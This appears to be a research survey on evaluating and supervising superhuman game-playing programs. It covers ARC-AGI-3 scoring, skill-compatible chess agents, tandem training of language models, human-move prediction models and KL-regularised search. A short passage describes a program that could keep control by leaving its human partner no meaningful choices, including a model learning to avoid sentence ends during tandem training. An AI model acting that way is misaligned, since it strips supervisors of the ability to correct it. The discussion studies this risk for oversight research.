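*ARC-AGI-3*, a set of video-game-like puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a recent example of result-based evaluation. The games give no instructions. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains, the player has to discover what it controls, what each action does and what counts as winning. There are 25 public games and, according to *Schema* (2026), another 110 that the foundation reserves for its own evaluations and for competitions. Keeping these games private makes it harder for developers to prepare a system for the test.

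The score compares the number of actions an AI agent takes with the number that people needed:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

For each level, *VISTA* (2026) gives the human figure as the upper-median number of actions among first-time players who completed it, which is about the middle of that group. In the example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a level takes a person 10 actions and an agent 100, so the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, as in this invented game:

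| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | not finished | 0% |

The game score is (1 × 25% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 0%) / 6 = 37.5%. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished, which is 50% here, so finishing the first level very fast cannot make up for not finishing the third.

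People set the standard in this benchmark, but the agent does not have to behave like them. It could solve a level by a route that no person took and still earn full marks, as long as it used no more actions than the human baseline. Copying a person's first few attempts, including the false starts, would earn it no extra credit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that the metric is meant to formally compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn. *VISTA* describes another benchmark, AI GameStore, that also uses human players as the standard, rescaling scores so that the median person gets 100.

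Leading AI models scored below 1% at the benchmark's release, which left them plenty of room to improve. However, unlike an Elo rating, a game score has an upper limit of 100%. The benchmark therefore shows whether an agent has reached the human standard of efficiency, but is little help in measuring how far beyond it the agent has gone.

### Conditions for relying on results

Good results are enough to justify trust in a program only under certain conditions:

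- The measure of success covers everything that people want from the program.
- People learn the result in time to act on it.
- The tests represent the cases that the program will meet in use.
- People can afford the failures.

Chess meets the first condition as long as the program plays for itself, because the rules define wins, draws and losses exactly. It doesn't meet the condition when a person uses the program for advice or takes over from it. The engine that recommended a rook sacrifice in the earlier example may have an excellent record, but that record measures results when the engine plays the remaining moves itself. Outside games, the measure of success is often a substitute for what people want. Cheung's "cures" have no scoring rule comparable to checkmate, since a drug that shrinks a tumour may shorten the patient's life. As Farquhar and colleagues argue, unfamiliar strategies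 are much less trustworthy when the reward may be wrong.

A chess game also produces a result within hours, and developers can run thousands of games before anyone relies on a new version. These results are more useful to someone choosing a program than to someone who has to approve its next move, because the result of the current game is still unknown. A doctor who receives an odd recommendation from a program faces much the same problem. The program's past record may be the best evidence available, but the patient's outcome will come too late to guide the decision.

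Chess tests are usually representative if the program will later face the same kinds of opponent. Even then, a long run without a loss doesn't rule out rare failures. A program with a 3% chance of losing each game would still go 100 games without a loss about 5% of the time. Results against ordinary opponents also may not predict results against opponents who search for a weakness, and researchers have found exploitable weaknesses in superhuman Go programs. In games such as Diplomacy and Hanabi, success also depends on human partners, so results against copies of the program may not carry over to games with people.

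When a chess program fails, it loses a game and some rating points. Vetoes are easier to justify when mistakes do more harm. If a faulty decision lost 100 units instead of 10, and blocking a sound one still lost 2, vetoing every strange decision would be worthwhile once about 2% of them were faulty, instead of 17%.

After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, a journalist at the press conference asked what would happen if a medical system made a recommendation that looked like a mistake and experts did not dare to question it. Irpan reports that Hassabis said AlphaGo was a prototype playing a game, and that healthcare would require stringent testing. Such testing is still a way of judging a system by its results, so the view that good results are enough can extend beyond games. But testing needs enough cases to reveal uncommon failures, and in medicine some of those cases would be patients whom a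 faulty system could harm.

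## The case for play that weaker partners can follow

Some researchers take a position between the two described so far. They want a weaker partner to be able to use what a program does, by continuing from the positions it creates or by learning what it knows. They don't require the program to play the moves people would, but they don't accept wins alone either, because an engine's record covers only games in which it plays every move itself.

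In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) call a program skill-compatible if a much weaker player could replace it at any point in a game and still do well. They define a move as interpretable if and only if a weaker player can find an effective way to continue from it. This definition doesn't require anyone to explain the move, which is useful in chess because some good moves may have no short explanation. Researchers can also measure this kind of interpretability by letting the weaker player continue and counting the wins.

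### Two ways to share a game

Hamade and colleagues tested this with two team formats. In the coin-flip format, called Stochastic Tag Team, each side consists of a strong program (the senior) and a weak one (the junior). Before every move, a fair coin flip determines which of them moves, and they may not consult. The junior makes about half of the team's moves, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The senior therefore has to compete with a strong opposing senior while leaving positions that its junior can handle.

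The other format is hand and brain, a variant that chess players already enjoy. The stronger partner, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weaker partner, the hand, decides which knight to move and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often names a piece that suits his partner better than the objectively best one.

Hamade and colleagues compare the coin-flip format to a self-driving car that may return control to the driver at any moment, and hand and brain to a program that narrows down a list of stocks for a person to choose from. The weak partner in most of their experiments was Maia 1100, the version of Maia that predicts the moves of players rated 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile of skill there. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia 1100 with Leela, so the two teams differed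 only in their strong partner. The researchers limited Leela's search to save time and estimated its rating at about 3050, which is still superhuman.

### Three designs for a compatible partner

The Tree agent, the simplest of their three designs, adds Monte Carlo tree search to Maia. Maia's policy and value guide the search, so it concentrates on moves that a player rated 1100 would likely make. The agent needs no superhuman engine.

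The Attuned agent starts as a copy of Leela. Hamade and colleagues trained it further on most of the 10,000 games they generated between teams of Leela and Maia. Its value function learned to predict results when Maia makes some of the moves, and its policy learned from the moves of both partners.

The Expector agent, which is not trained, uses models of the other players to predict the next two plies. In the coin-flip format, either opponent may reply to its move, and then either member of its own team may continue, which gives four equally likely cases. The Expector simulates each case, uses Leela to estimate the chance of winning from the resulting position, and picks the move with the highest average chance.

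Take the engine's rook sacrifice from the earlier example and compare it with a quiet move (the numbers are invented):

| Who replies, and who continues | Chance of winning after the sacrifice | Chance of winning after the quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing senior, own senior | 90% | 70% |
| Opposing senior, own junior | 20% | 60% |
| Opposing junior, own senior | 98% | 80% |
| Opposing junior, own junior | 40% | 70% |
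| Average | 62% | 70% |

An ordinary engine considers only the case in the top row and sacrifices the rook. The Expector plays the quiet move, because its junior would probably not find the continuation. In hand and brain, the Expector similarly averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece, so it avoids naming a knight if one knight move is brilliant but Maia would probably choose another.

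### Weaker alone, stronger in a team

The table shows each agent's win share, which counts a draw as half a win. A team as good as its opponents would score 50%.

| Strong partner | Coin-flip team against Leela's team | Hand-and-brain team against Leela's team | Alone against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
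| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The standard errors are about half a percentage point for the three agents' team scores and up to 1.5 points for the rest. The last column gives the coin-flip versions of the Expector and the Attuned agent. The Attuned agent trained for hand and brain scored only 4.5% against Leela alone. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different hand-and-brain scores, 55% for the Expector and 56% for the Attuned agent.)

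All three agents beat Leela as team members, although Leela easily beat each of them in ordinary chess. The Expector scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, which makes it about 315 points weaker under the Elo formula. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team, an advantage of about 120 points. Hamade and colleagues conclude that skill-compatibility is a separate quality from playing strength.

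But by the same arithmetic, this quality seems to have come with a large loss of playing strength. If Leela's rating was about 3050, the Expector and the Attuned agent were playing at a little over 2700, below Carlsen's peak, and the Tree agent was hundreds of points lower still. These conversions are rough, but they make it doubtful that any of the three was superhuman by itself. A variant of the Attuned agent that learned only from Leela's moves kept more of its strength, scoring 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, but its team won only 52% in the coin-flip format.

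Playing like one's partner is not enough to be a good partner. The last row of the table is a control for the possibility that Leela is a bad partner simply because it is so strong, and that any weaker partner that played more like Maia would do better. Hamade and colleagues made Maia the senior as well, so that the senior resembled the junior as closely as possible, but the team's score fell to 7.5% in the coin-flip format and 27.5% in hand and brain. The Tree agent uses the same model of human moves as Maia and does far better because it also looks ahead.

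### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

To find out how the agents won, Hamade and colleagues used Leela to estimate how many percentage points each move took off the team's chance of winning. In the Expector's games, Leela made the better moves, losing an average of 1.16 points per move compared with the Expector's 1.37. But the Expector's junior lost 3.37 points per move compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior, so the Expector gained 0.84 points through the juniors' moves and gave up 0.21 through its own.

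Since both juniors were copies of Maia 1100, this gap must come from the positions they had to play. A senior can help its own junior by leaving it easy positions, or trick the opposing junior by leaving it difficult ones. The researchers measured tricking as the difference between a junior's loss right after the opposing senior moved and its loss right after the opposing junior moved. The Expector's moves raised the opposing junior's loss by 1.38 points, while Leela's lowered it by 0.27. They measured helping in the same way at the partner's next turn. When the opposing senior moved in between, the Expector reduced its junior's loss by 1.88 points, compared with 0.12 for Leela. When the opposing junior moved in between, the reductions were 0.61 and 0.30.

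The Tree and Attuned agents relied more on long-term effects. Their juniors played better than Leela's, by 0.56 points for the Tree agent and 0.37 for the Attuned agent, even when neither senior had made either of the last two moves. The Attuned agent did not help its junior's next move measurably more than Leela did.

For supervision, only a program's help to its partner matters, because a person who takes over gains nothing from its skill at setting traps unless the opponent is weak too. Hamade and colleagues built one version of the Expector that only tricked opponents, which scored 62.5%, and another that only helped its partner, which scored 57.0%. A supervisor could therefore use much less of the Expector's advantage than its 66.5% score suggests. In hand and brain, only the Expector improved its own hand's moves. The Tree agent had the best score but led its hand to play slightly worse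 moves than Maia would have chosen unaided. Its advantage seems to have come from leaving its opponents with harder problems.

### How much the program must know about its partner

An agent built for one partner may not suit another. When Hamade and colleagues replaced both juniors with Maia 1900, which imitates stronger players, the agents built for Maia 1100 scored lower in the coin-flip format. The Tree agent fell from 56.5% to 41.5%, the Expector to 53.0% and the Attuned agent to 51.5%. Agents built for Maia 1900 did better with Maia 1100, scoring between 51% and 55%. The researchers suspect that agents built for the weaker junior play dubious moves to set traps that Maia 1900 doesn't fall for.

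The junior partner's style mattered as well as its strength. Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish to the level of Maia 1100, though it chose very different moves. With this program as the junior on both teams, the Expector and the Attuned agent built for Maia each scored 44%, so they were now worse partners than Leela. A program meant to suit a person therefore needs a good model of how people play as well as how strong they are. This position is closer to the case for human-like play than it first appears, because the program has to predict what a person would do next, even though it may choose moves that no person would.

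The model can be approximate. Hamade and colleagues also used 23 programs that each imitate one particular Lichess player, rated between 1400 and 1900. For each program, the Expector used the generic version of Maia nearest in rating as its model. Its median score was 53.3%, and its lead over Leela's team was statistically significant for 18 of the 23.

The main limit of these experiments is that the weak partners were all programs. Maia predicts a person's move without looking ahead, but even weak players sometimes look ahead. People can also get used to a partner, misread its plan or lose confidence after a mistake, and Maia does none of these things. Hamade and colleagues call experiments with human players a natural next step. Such experiments would still not show how well people supervise, because the juniors only had to continue the game and never had to approve a senior's move or notice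 that it was faulty.

### The same idea outside chess

Researchers have since applied the coin flip to language models, which write out their reasoning in words. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a senior and a junior model take turns at random while solving school mathematics problems, and rewarded the senior when the joint solution was correct. The senior had learned a special notation for calculations that the junior did not use. Within 20 training updates, its use of the notation fell from 99% to zero, although it was never told which notation was unfamiliar to the junior. It remained more accurate than the junior.

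Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated this with a more capable model and competition mathematics. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior, made before training. They compared tandem training with ordinary training, in which the model works alone and earns a reward for a correct final answer. The two trained models were about equally good alone, solving 54.9% and 55.6% of the problems within four attempts. When the junior wrote every other step, the model from tandem training kept 99.8% of its solo score and the other kept 94.3%. The gap in problems solved was 2.3 percentage points, which is modest given standard errors of about the same size.

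Jiao and colleagues trained another model alone, using KL regularisation to penalise it for departing from the junior's choices. With a strong penalty, the model kept 98.0% of its solo score when it shared the work, but the solo score itself fell to 50.2%. In this experiment, training with a weaker partner preserved more ability than forcing the model to resemble that partner.

Jiao and colleagues also warn that a successful handover doesn't prove understanding. The junior may correct the senior's errors or solve part of the problem its own way. In chess, likewise, a junior may play a good move without having grasped why the senior steered the game to that position.

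### Teaching the supervisor

Developers could try to raise the partner's level instead of adapting the program to the partner. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They point out that a program may be superhuman because it calculates more, reasons in new ways about things people already know, or has knowledge that people lack. Their method is meant for the last two, since people can't be taught to calculate as fast as a computer.

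AlphaZero's network represents each position as long lists of numbers. Earlier work had shown that familiar ideas leave traces in these numbers. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), researchers could predict many human chess concepts from them, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues searched for unfamiliar concepts in four steps:

1. They described each candidate concept as a vector, a direction in the space of these numbers. Among the vectors that met the conditions for a concept, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size. This tends to set most entries to zero and removes irrelevant information. They drew on AlphaZero's search as well as its network, so that a concept could describe a plan lasting several moves.
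2. They kept only concepts containing information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
3. They tried to teach each concept to another AI system that did not know it, and kept the concepts that helped this system with a task.
4. They turned the remaining concepts into puzzles, each consisting of a position that illustrates the concept and AlphaZero's solution.

In one of the puzzles, White has been attacking on the side of the board where Black's king stands, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1, on White's back row, to regroup the pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues call this the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

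In the study, four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to find the right moves before and after seeing AlphaZero's choices in example positions. All four improved, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They suggest that people learn early which ideas belong to which kind of position, while AlphaZero learned without such habits. In the PNAS version, Schut and colleagues (2025) present the study as evidence that machine-guided teaching is possible "at the highest human level".

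Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is or who else would get it. Schut and colleagues chose top players partly because they are the most likely to grasp an idea just beyond human knowledge, so a club player might learn little from the same puzzles. A before-and-after comparison also makes it hard to separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The grandmasters improved at finding AlphaZero's moves, but a supervisor also has to notice when a move is wrong, and someone who had only learned to agree with AlphaZero would approve its mistakes.

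### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers a larger but less controlled example. Professionals adopted some of AlphaGo's strategies, and the investment firm Baillie Gifford (2026) reports that the quality of players' decisions measurably improved. The best-known study of this, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, PNAS, 2023), connects the improvement, as its title indicates, with new moves and not only with better execution of old ones.

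This supports the hope that people can learn from a program that isn't designed to play like them. AlphaGo's developers had not adapted its moves to any student, and the strangeness of its play was part of what made it worth studying. However, professional Go players all encountered strong programs at about the same time, so the programs' influence is hard to separate from other changes in training and competition.

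Players may also make better moves without having better judgement. They can memorise a program's opening moves, as chess players do, and will then score well on any measure that uses a program to grade moves. For a supervisor, a better test would be how well players judge unfamiliar positions, where they can't rely on memorised moves.

### A partner with nothing left to decide

One objection to skill-compatibility is that a strong program can make its partner's mistakes harmless by making its partner's choices unimportant. Suppose a person and a program play Black together. The person may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six, while the program makes all the other moves. If the program aims only to win and the person is a weak player, the program may do best to shut the queen in behind Black's other pieces. The person still has the right to move the queen but can do nothing useful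 with it. The program gains more from this when the gap in skill is larger.

The definition of skill-compatibility doesn't rule this out. A junior who is in check and has only one legal move cannot make a mistake, so the position is perfectly skill-compatible. But a supervisor who took over at that point could not correct anything either. Jiao and colleagues faced a related problem when they designed their training. If the models could change places only at the end of a sentence, the senior might learn to avoid ending its sentences and so keep control. They flipped the coin at every word instead, because a model can hardly write fluently without starting new words.

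One reply is that the program was given the wrong goal. Its human partner presumably wants both to play and to win, and the goal covered only winning. Developers could reward the program for leaving its partner several reasonable moves, and accept that it would win somewhat less often. They would then have to define a real choice, which is harder than defining a win.

The chess experiments also provide some evidence that a program can be compatible with a weaker partner and still leave that partner choice. In hand and brain, the hand gets its way whenever the brain names the type of piece that the hand wanted to move. From the figures that Hamade and colleagues report, this happened on about 59% of turns with Leela as the brain and about 70% with the Tree agent, which was the more successful partner. These figures cover only individual moves, however. A program could respect its partner's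 wishes on every turn and still have steered the game, many moves earlier, to a position where those wishes made no difference.

### Losing the skill to judge

Another worry is that people who work with a helpful program may lose the ability to work without it. Briefly's *The hidden costs of 'helpful' AI* summarises a *Nature* essay of the same name, which discusses the experiment by Hamade and colleagues. The essay supports testing whether people can act productively on a program's output, and not only whether they understand it, but argues that chess is a simple case. Doctors, lawyers and teachers continually adjust their practices, so a profession also needs to keep its ability to innovate. A program that always leaves its partner an easy next step could pass the chess test while the profession's ability to innovate declines.

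Experiments with other kinds of AI assistance make the concern plausible. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had an AI assistant, but when they lost it after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one. A supervisor who takes over from a program is in much the same situation, although these trials tested only brief use and did not involve a program designed to suit its partner.

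In a study of chess learners reported by INSEAD Knowledge, students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less than students for whom the system decided when to give it. The gap was smaller for the most motivated students but did not disappear, and it was no smaller for advanced players than for beginners.

Supporters of followable play can answer that these results are evidence against convenient help, not against making a program easier to follow. A superhuman engine that ignores its partner is not obviously better for people's skills. One reader of *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* comments that Go engines' great strength makes them worse partners for playing and reviewing games. The kind of teaching that Schut and colleagues tried is meant to make people more skilled.

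The answer works better for teaching than for skill-compatible play. A teacher can ask the student to propose a move before revealing the program's, and choose positions that are difficult but not hopeless. Training for skill-compatibility rewards nearly the opposite, because a senior wins more games by keeping its junior out of difficult positions.

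## How closely programs match human play, and what it costs in strength

Researchers usually measure how human-like a program is by its move-matching accuracy, the share of human moves it matches. The best programs now match about 57% of people's moves in online chess. Up to the level of strong human players, programs with higher accuracy have mostly been stronger too. There is little evidence on whether accuracy and strength can still increase together in a program that beats every human.

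### What the accuracy figures count

The test compares a program's first choice with the move a person played in a recorded game, and the program is usually given the players' ratings. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built nine test sets for Maia from Lichess games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, with roughly 500,000 positions in each. They excluded the fastest kinds of game. They also dropped the first ten plies of each game, because many players know the opening by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left, because those may be close to random. Later studies kept most of these rules, so the usual figures describe play after the opening and without severe time pressure.

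No program can predict human moves with 100% accuracy, because people choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of players in some position take a pawn and 40% castle, a program that predicts the capture will be right 60% of the time, and no program can do better without more information about the players. A player's rating helps, since players of different strength tend to choose differently, but players with the same rating also disagree. Nobody knows the highest accuracy possible for chess as a whole, so 57% could be close to it or well short of it.

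A low score doesn't prove that a program plays unlike a human, either. In the same tests, the strongest version of Leela chose the same move as Stockfish at its deepest setting in only 47% of positions, about as often as Leela matched people (46% at best). Many positions offer several good moves, and two strong engines may pick different ones.

### Why a weakened engine does not resemble a weaker person

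The simplest way to get a human-like opponent would be to weaken a superhuman engine. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this with 15 versions of Stockfish, limited to searching between 1 and 15 plies ahead. These versions matched 33% to 41% of human moves. Every version whose results they report, even those with very shallow search, matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. The 15-ply version matched the moves of players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100.

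The best way to predict a weak player's moves with Stockfish is therefore to use one of its strongest versions, even though these play far better than the person. Limiting the search makes Stockfish lose more games, but not in the way that people do. One likely reason is that a five-ply search finds every tactic within five plies and none beyond, while a person finds some long tactics and misses some short ones.

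Another way to weaken an engine such as Leela is to stop its training early. The eight versions that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested differed greatly in accuracy, but each one matched players of all levels about equally well. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it did not resemble players of any particular strength.

### How Maia learns

Maia keeps Leela's type of network but replaces self-play with imitation learning. It has nine models, one for each rating band, each trained on 12 million games between players in that band. Each model takes the position and the previous 12 plies as input and plays the move its policy gives the highest probability, without any search. Including the earlier plies raised accuracy by about 3 points, while adding a small search of ten passes lowered it by 5 to 10 points.

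Each model is most accurate for players near its own band. Maia 1900 matches 52.9% of moves by players rated 1900 but only 46% of moves by players rated 1100. Even that lowest figure equals the best result of any version of Stockfish or Leela on any of the nine bands.

The nine models also resemble one another more than their ratings might suggest. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions, although the players they imitate are 800 rating points apart. If players at those two levels agree as often as the models do, a very large difference in results can come from about a third of the moves.

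### From Maia to Maia-3

Zhang and colleagues assembled the test set now commonly used to compare programs. It contains 884,049 positions from 2022 Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually had three to five minutes for all their moves. The margin of error is about 0.1 points for every program in the table.

| Program | Year | Search | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (the model nearest in rating) | 2020 | no | 51.6% |
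| Maia-2 | 2024 | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | no | 53.7% |
| Allie | 2025 | no | 55.7% |
| Allie | 2025 | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | no | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 is a general language model that OpenAI did not design for chess. The table includes it because its training text included many chess games and it matched human play better than Maia did. Allie builds on the same idea by treating a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. It learned from 91 million games, and one network covers all levels because its input includes both players' ratings.

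*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) returned to modelling the board. Its network, also called Chessformer, represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns which squares affect one another in a given position, such as those a rook's move apart. Maia-3 is this network trained on human games. Its largest version has 79 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, compared with 355 million for Allie. A version with only 5 million reached 55.4%. Most of the recent progress therefore came from better design rather than a larger network.

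### Thinking time, and even games

Allie's predicted thinking times have a correlation of about 0.70 with the real ones. Zhang and colleagues used these predictions to decide how much the program should search:

number of passes = c × predicted thinking time in seconds, rounded down

They set the constant c so that Allie made 50 passes per move on average. If c were 10, Allie would make 10 passes before an obvious recapture that people play in one second, and 200 before a difficult decision that takes them 20 seconds.

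Zhang and colleagues then put Maia and four versions of Allie on Lichess, where the five programs played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. They grouped the opponents into bands of 200 rating points and, for each band, compared the program's performance rating with its opponents' average rating. The gap between the two ratings would be zero for a program that always gave its opponent an even game.

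| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (nearest in rating) | 146 | 336 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search, moves drawn at random from its policy | 127 | 351 | 2136 |
| Allie, no search, set to 2500, always its first choice | 328 | 677 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 passes for every move | 80 | 166 | 2318 |
| Allie, passes in proportion to thinking time | 49 | 95 | 2528 |

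The third row has large gaps because that version played at full strength against everyone. Telling a program to play like someone rated 2500 does not give it that player's strength. Only the version that searched longer where people think longer kept up with opponents of that rating.

Move-matching accuracy barely reflects this difference in strength. It is 55.7% without search and 55.9% with either kind of search, yet performance ratings against the strongest opponents range from 2136 to 2528. A few moves decide most games, and an average over hundreds of thousands of positions gives those moves little weight. Search did improve the match with players rated 2300 and above, but the overall average hides this.

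Zhang and colleagues describe Allie as reaching grandmaster level. The comparison is loose, because a 2500 rating on Lichess puts a player in roughly the top 1 in 250 on the site, and Lichess ratings come from a different pool of players than official ones. Opponents complained that Allie blundered late in the game and paused for a long time when only one move made sense. They all knew they were playing a program, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have taken it for a person.

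### People short of time

The 30-second rule excludes the moments when people play worst. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) includes them. Dziwniel and Lu took the Chessformer design and added the game's time limits, the time left on both clocks and the time the players had spent on their last eight plies. For comparison, they trained a second model in the same way but without clock information. The test used about 1.5 million positions from May 2026, including very fast games, so the results aren't directly comparable with Maia-3's 57.1%.

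Giving the model clock information raised overall accuracy only from 55.46% to 56.19%, but the gain was 2.45 points for players with less than 5% of their time left. The models differed more clearly in their mistakes in such positions, where the blunder rate was 11.6% for people, 11.4% for the model with the clock and 9.5% for the model without it. People took 1.2 seconds per move on average, while the model with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds and the model without it predicted 3.1.

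川勝 reports that Dziwniel and Lu's model also beat Maia-3 by 4.92 points when players were about to run out of time. This is a weak criticism of Maia-3, because its developers deliberately left such positions out of its training. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) found a larger overall benefit from the clock, 2.38 points, but with a different design and only for rapid games, which are slower than blitz.

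A program under supervision has no reason to imitate the mistakes people make when they are short of time, and one of Dziwniel and Lu's checks suggests how to avoid them. When they gave their model the same positions from real time trouble but told it that the players had plenty of time, its blunder rate fell from 11.4% to 9.0%. So a developer can ask for the moves people would play under good conditions, as well as the moves they did play. The remaining 9% shows that more time to think would remove only part of human error.

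### What a single predicted move leaves out

Move-matching accuracy counts only a program's first choice, so a program can score higher by being more predictable than people. In the earlier position, a program that always takes the pawn matches 60% of players. A program that takes it 60% of the time and castles 40% of the time reproduces the players' overall split, but it matches a randomly chosen player only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

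Other measures use the whole policy. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) reports "expected accuracy", the average probability that a program gave to the move the person played. This accounts for a program's uncertainty but has the same bias, since in the example it again gives 60% to the program that always captures and 52% to the one that varies. Negative log-likelihood corrects this. It averages the negative logarithm of the same probability, so a program scores much worse if it treats a common move as nearly impossible. Lower scores are better, and in the example a program with probabilities of 60% and 40% gets 0.67, while one with 99% and 1% gets 1.85.

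Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, go further and argue that accuracy penalises the natural variation in human play. They adapted Maia-2 to imitate 16 individual champions, including Kasparov and Bobby Fischer, and then added a search of 100 passes. Search cut the average accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%, but it brought the program's overall mix of moves closer to the champion's. To measure this, they placed each move on a two-dimensional map according to the position before and after it, divided the map into 225 cells, and compared how often the champion's and the program's moves fell in each cell. On a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (completely different), search reduced the average difference from 0.141 to 0.101.

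By this measure, search made the program play more like the champions, even though it chose their actual moves much less often. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may come from smoothing, because a search that spreads a program's moves over more cells can bring the totals closer without capturing anyone's style. With search, the program still differed from its champion about as much as the two most similar champions differed from each other (0.101), whereas two samples of the same champion's games never differed by more than 0.069.

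A supervisor who has to approve moves needs each one to make sense in the position on the board. Accuracy and negative log-likelihood are more relevant to this than the mix of moves over many games, because a program could castle, attack and trade pieces exactly as often as Kasparov did and do each of them at the wrong time.

### Putting a price on unfamiliar moves

Instead of copying people outright, a program can look for the best result and pay a penalty for departing from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed this approach, which goes by the name of KL regularisation. It starts from an anchor policy τ, which a network has learned from human games and which gives each move a the probability τ(a). The program then chooses its own policy π so as to maximise

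Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a))

The first sum is the expected value of the program's play, where Q(a) is the estimated value of each move. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how much the divergence counts. Taking the derivative for each move, and requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives the solution: π(a) is proportional to

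τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

When λ is very large, the exponential is nearly the same for all moves, so the program plays like the anchor policy. As λ approaches zero, it picks the move with the highest value.

Suppose that a position offers a familiar move with τ = 0.9999 and Q = 0.50, and a strange one with τ = 0.0001 and Q = 0.60. The strange move is as unlikely as Google's estimate for Move 37, but it raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The ratio of its probability to that of the familiar move is

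(0.0001 / 0.9999) × exp(0.10 / λ)

| λ | Probability of the strange move |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% |
| 0.02 | 1.5% |
| 0.01086 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 69% |
| 0.005 | over 99.99% |

The strange move becomes the more likely choice only when λ falls below about 0.011. The program's behaviour changes abruptly around that point, so setting λ slightly too low could make it play very differently.

Under the same formula, an unusual move becomes a likelier choice than a familiar one only if it is better by at least λ × log(τ of the familiar move / τ of the unusual move). With λ = 0.02, a move with a human probability of 1 in 10,000 must raise the chance of winning by about 18 percentage points. A move that 1% of people would play must raise it by about 9 points if the other 99% would play the familiar move.

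The program loses strength here because it mostly gives up improvements in results that are smaller than the penalty for strangeness, though it keeps the large ones. A supervisor would see fewer strange moves, and the program would rate each one much better than the alternative. These ratings are the program's own, so if a fault makes it overrate a strange move by more than the penalty, the penalty will not stop it.

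### Search that made programs both stronger and more human

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues did not need a new algorithm, because ordinary Monte Carlo tree search already approximates a related objective. That objective reverses the divergence, swapping τ and π in the second sum. It mainly penalises a program for neglecting moves that people often play, and penalises it less for playing moves that people rarely play. In the example, the strange move would become the likelier choice once λ fell below about 0.05 instead of 0.011. The two versions therefore need different settings, though Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered little for their purposes.

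The constant c in the search formula controls how strongly the search is pulled towards human play. It multiplies the policy's probability for each move, so the higher c is, the more closely the search follows the anchor policy rather than the values. Jacob and colleagues tried several settings of c with 50 passes per move. They used three of the Maia models for chess and trained their own network for Go on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows move-matching accuracy.

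| Anchor policy | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search raised accuracy in every row, but giving the program too much freedom to depart from human play lowered it below the starting point. This explains why search only lowered accuracy in McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's experiment. According to Jacob and colleagues, that experiment used the settings of a normal engine, which allowed too much of this freedom.

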